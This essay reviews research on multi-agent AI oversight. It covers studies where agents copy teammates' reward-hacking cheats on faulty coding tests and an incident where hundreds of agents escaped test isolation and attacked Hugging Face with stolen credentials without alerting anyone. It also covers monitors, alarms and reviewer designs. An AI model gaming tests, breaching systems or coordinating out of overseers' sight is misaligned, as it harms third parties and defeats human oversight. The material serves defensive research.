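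Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how often agents cheat on programming problems. Each agent got a problem with a faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent would fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent would write code that gave the wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model behind about 80% of the agents in the study, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

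Vaid then put 408 agents running this model into teams. In the first round, before they could see one another's work, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that weren't given it. Copies of one model can therefore differ over whether to cheat, but a small change in their shared instructions can make many more of them do it.

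### Cheating that spreads by example

In later rounds, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and the effect appeared in every OpenAI model. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 96% of cases (up from 44% with none), gpt-4.1 in 86% (up from 9%) and gpt-5.6-terra in 58% (up from 17%).

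Disagreement is almost useless as a signal at the highest of these rates. If each of three agents cheats 7% of the time and one of them cheats, the formula above gives a 99.5% chance that at least one of the other two doesn't. If each cheats 94% of the time, that chance falls to 12%.

Agents seem to treat the label as permission, since they often cited it in their reasoning. But the record also shows them a method that works. When the record included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%.

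In another experiment, more encouraging for panels, a separate copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. So a model that readily copies a cheat while stuck on an impossible task can still recognise one when its only job is to review. Reviewers who aren't doing the task should therefore catch far more than the 12% above. Rejection didn't stop the cheating from spreading, though. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated too.

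Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Imitation may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The spread also depended on the task. Cheating reached 30% of agents on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another.

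Objections worked best when they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A system that escalates on dissent should therefore hold back the disputed work until a human has decided. If it approves the work and only notifies someone, other agents may copy it before anyone reads the message.

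These experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

### Objections in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to leave messages. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About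 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in soon after it began. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

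METR describes some dissent. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another held back from shutting down Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed the email had itself found the credentials that started the attack.

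No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach a human but didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

The agents had their own procedures for disagreement. They posted "HOLD" and "VETO" messages, often to stop others from overwriting shared files. One agent announced a risky step, gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Monitoring these agents for conflict would have revealed disputes over who controlled a file, but hardly any over whether to attack Hugging Face.

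Shared dispositions explain part of this agreement. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate copies also had the same ideas without any contact. For example, the founder of the main message board didn't know that agents had set up another one about five hours earlier. Agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. A panel of such copies may need very little communication to act as a group.

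Coordination added a good deal to this. While one leading agent was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. In the debate about deceptive hypotheses, Cohen had doubted that one schemer would make such a sacrifice for others. However, many of these agents believed that they had already failed and had little to lose.

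The evidence on dissent is rough. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was analysing, and warned that its summaries might be too charitable. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that this method would fail if the models were covering for one another. Another worried that agents might coordinate in ways that no single transcript would reveal.

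The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and dozens of other cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

### An alarm that doesn't need an objection

A group's messages can lead an agent to break a rule even if each message looks harmless. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) proposes an alarm for such cases. The alarm examines the agent that is about to act and doesn't depend on whether any other agent objects.

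The alarm uses the model's own probabilities. Its support for a forbidden action, with a set S of messages in view, is

h(S) = log₂( P(forbidden action) / P(allowed action) ),

limited to values between 0 and 4. A support of 4 means odds of at least 16 to 1 in favour of the forbidden action. For each message, Chidichimo then calculates

necessity = h(all messages) − h(all messages except this one)

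sufficiency = h(this message alone) − h(no messages).

Suppose an agent must keep audit logging on, but two teammates each report that another system already stores the logs. Support for turning logging off is 4 with both reports or either one alone, and 0 with neither. Each report has a sufficiency of 4 but a necessity of 0, because the other can replace it. Chidichimo calls such messages *redundant*.

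The alarm sounds when the forbidden action is likely, the messages have made it more likely, and no single message accounts for most of the increase. To check the last condition, the method takes the smaller of each message's necessity and sufficiency, finds the largest of these values, and divides it by the total increase in support. The result must be at most 0.5. In the example it is 0, so the alarm can sound. If one report had caused the entire increase, the result would be 1 and the alarm would not sound.

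Chidichimo tested the alarm on 4,200 decisions by Llama agents in two simulated workplaces. In one, the agents broke a rule against switching off audit logging in 503 of 2,400 decisions. In the other, they never broke a rule that required an identity check for the requests they handled. For comparison, Chidichimo gave three leading models the rule and everything the deciding agent could see, and had them estimate the chance that the agent's next decision would break the rule.

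The table shows two tests. In the first, each monitor could give no more warnings than there were violations. In the second, Chidichimo set each monitor's cut-off on neutral cases, then applied it to cases where the agents faced incentives or pressure.

| Monitor | Correct warnings, limited number | Correct warnings, cut-off from neutral cases | Catch rate at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidichimo's alarm | 98% | 99% | 81% |
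| Claude Fable 5.1 (without the 649 cases it refused) | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 100% | 1% |

The alarm has an advantage over the other monitors because it directly uses the probabilities of the model that is about to act, while they have to predict what that model will do. When Chidichimo also showed them the action, nearly all their warnings were correct. A system that holds each action for review can show it to the monitors too, so it may gain little from the alarm. The alarm is more useful where nobody can inspect an action before it takes effect.

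The alarm also has narrower uses than its scores suggest. The operator has to specify the forbidden action in advance, and the alarm doesn't judge whether an action is wrong or give any warning at earlier steps. In another test, Gemini and GPT-6 Astra were much better than the alarm at telling harmful conversations from lookalikes in which the facts didn't connect. The 98% comes from the best of four versions, and without any filter on the messages, only 34% of warnings were correct. Chidichimo hasn't yet tested the alarm against agents that try to evade it. The company that funded the study employs Chidichimo, who also holds equity in it.

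The same method can identify which messages to remove so that the agent no longer breaks the rule. Of the 485 violations Chidichimo analysed, 61% depended on redundant messages. In those cases, removing only the most necessary message left a violation rate of 93%. An agent that refutes one teammate's claim may therefore change nothing if others have repeated it. Across all 485 cases, removing all the messages the method selected reduced the violation rate from 98% to 9%.

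But deletion can also make good decisions worse. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to identify impostors, the same procedure reduced the share of correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%. A warning should therefore prompt a review rather than automatic deletion. The method also slows down as conversations grow. With 500 messages, the full analysis of one decision took about 43 minutes on a powerful chip. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

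### Reviewers outside the group

Some models do object when others cheat. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a cheating peer and checked whether their final reports mentioned the cheating. Claude Opus mentioned it in at least 90% of reports and Claude Sonnet in 87%, while the other models did so in 0–20%. Telling the agents to expect an auditor mattered far less than the choice of model. Overall, 31% of reports mentioned the cheating with the announcement and 29% without it.

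A developer can't rely on brand when choosing a reviewer model. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer should therefore test each candidate reviewer in a group where it can see teammates cheating, because how a model behaves alone may reveal little about how it behaves in a group.

Separating a reviewer from the group can help even when both use the same model. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen the cheat. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared. This supports using fresh instances as reviewers, as internal independent review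 does.

A reviewer can still adopt the group's outlook by reading its messages. While working for METR's investigators, GPT-5.6 Sol took no part in the attack, yet it tended to see events as the attackers did. Hiding the messages from every reviewer would make some violations hard to recognize, because they make sense only in light of what the agents told one another. One reviewer could judge the proposed action against the user's instructions alone, while another, from a different developer, reads the messages. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and a reviewer that shares the group's aim would let the action through whether or not it read the messages.

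Agents that object also need a way to reach a person. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to disclose wrongdoing to outsiders. A more modest version would let any sub-agent pause an action and alert a human without the others' consent. In the Hugging Face incident, this would have helped the few agents that considered reporting but saw no way to do it, though it would have done nothing about the hundreds that never considered it.

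The voting rule also has to count a single objection as disagreement. Suppose a panel consists of one Claude Opus 5.5 and four gpt-5.6-luna agents that have worked on a task where they could see an accepted cheat. If they vote as they acted in Vaid's experiments, and the four gpt-5.6-luna agents choose independently, all four will back the cheat about 78% of the time while Claude objects. A rule that counts a 4–1 vote as agreement would then approve the cheat without calling a human.
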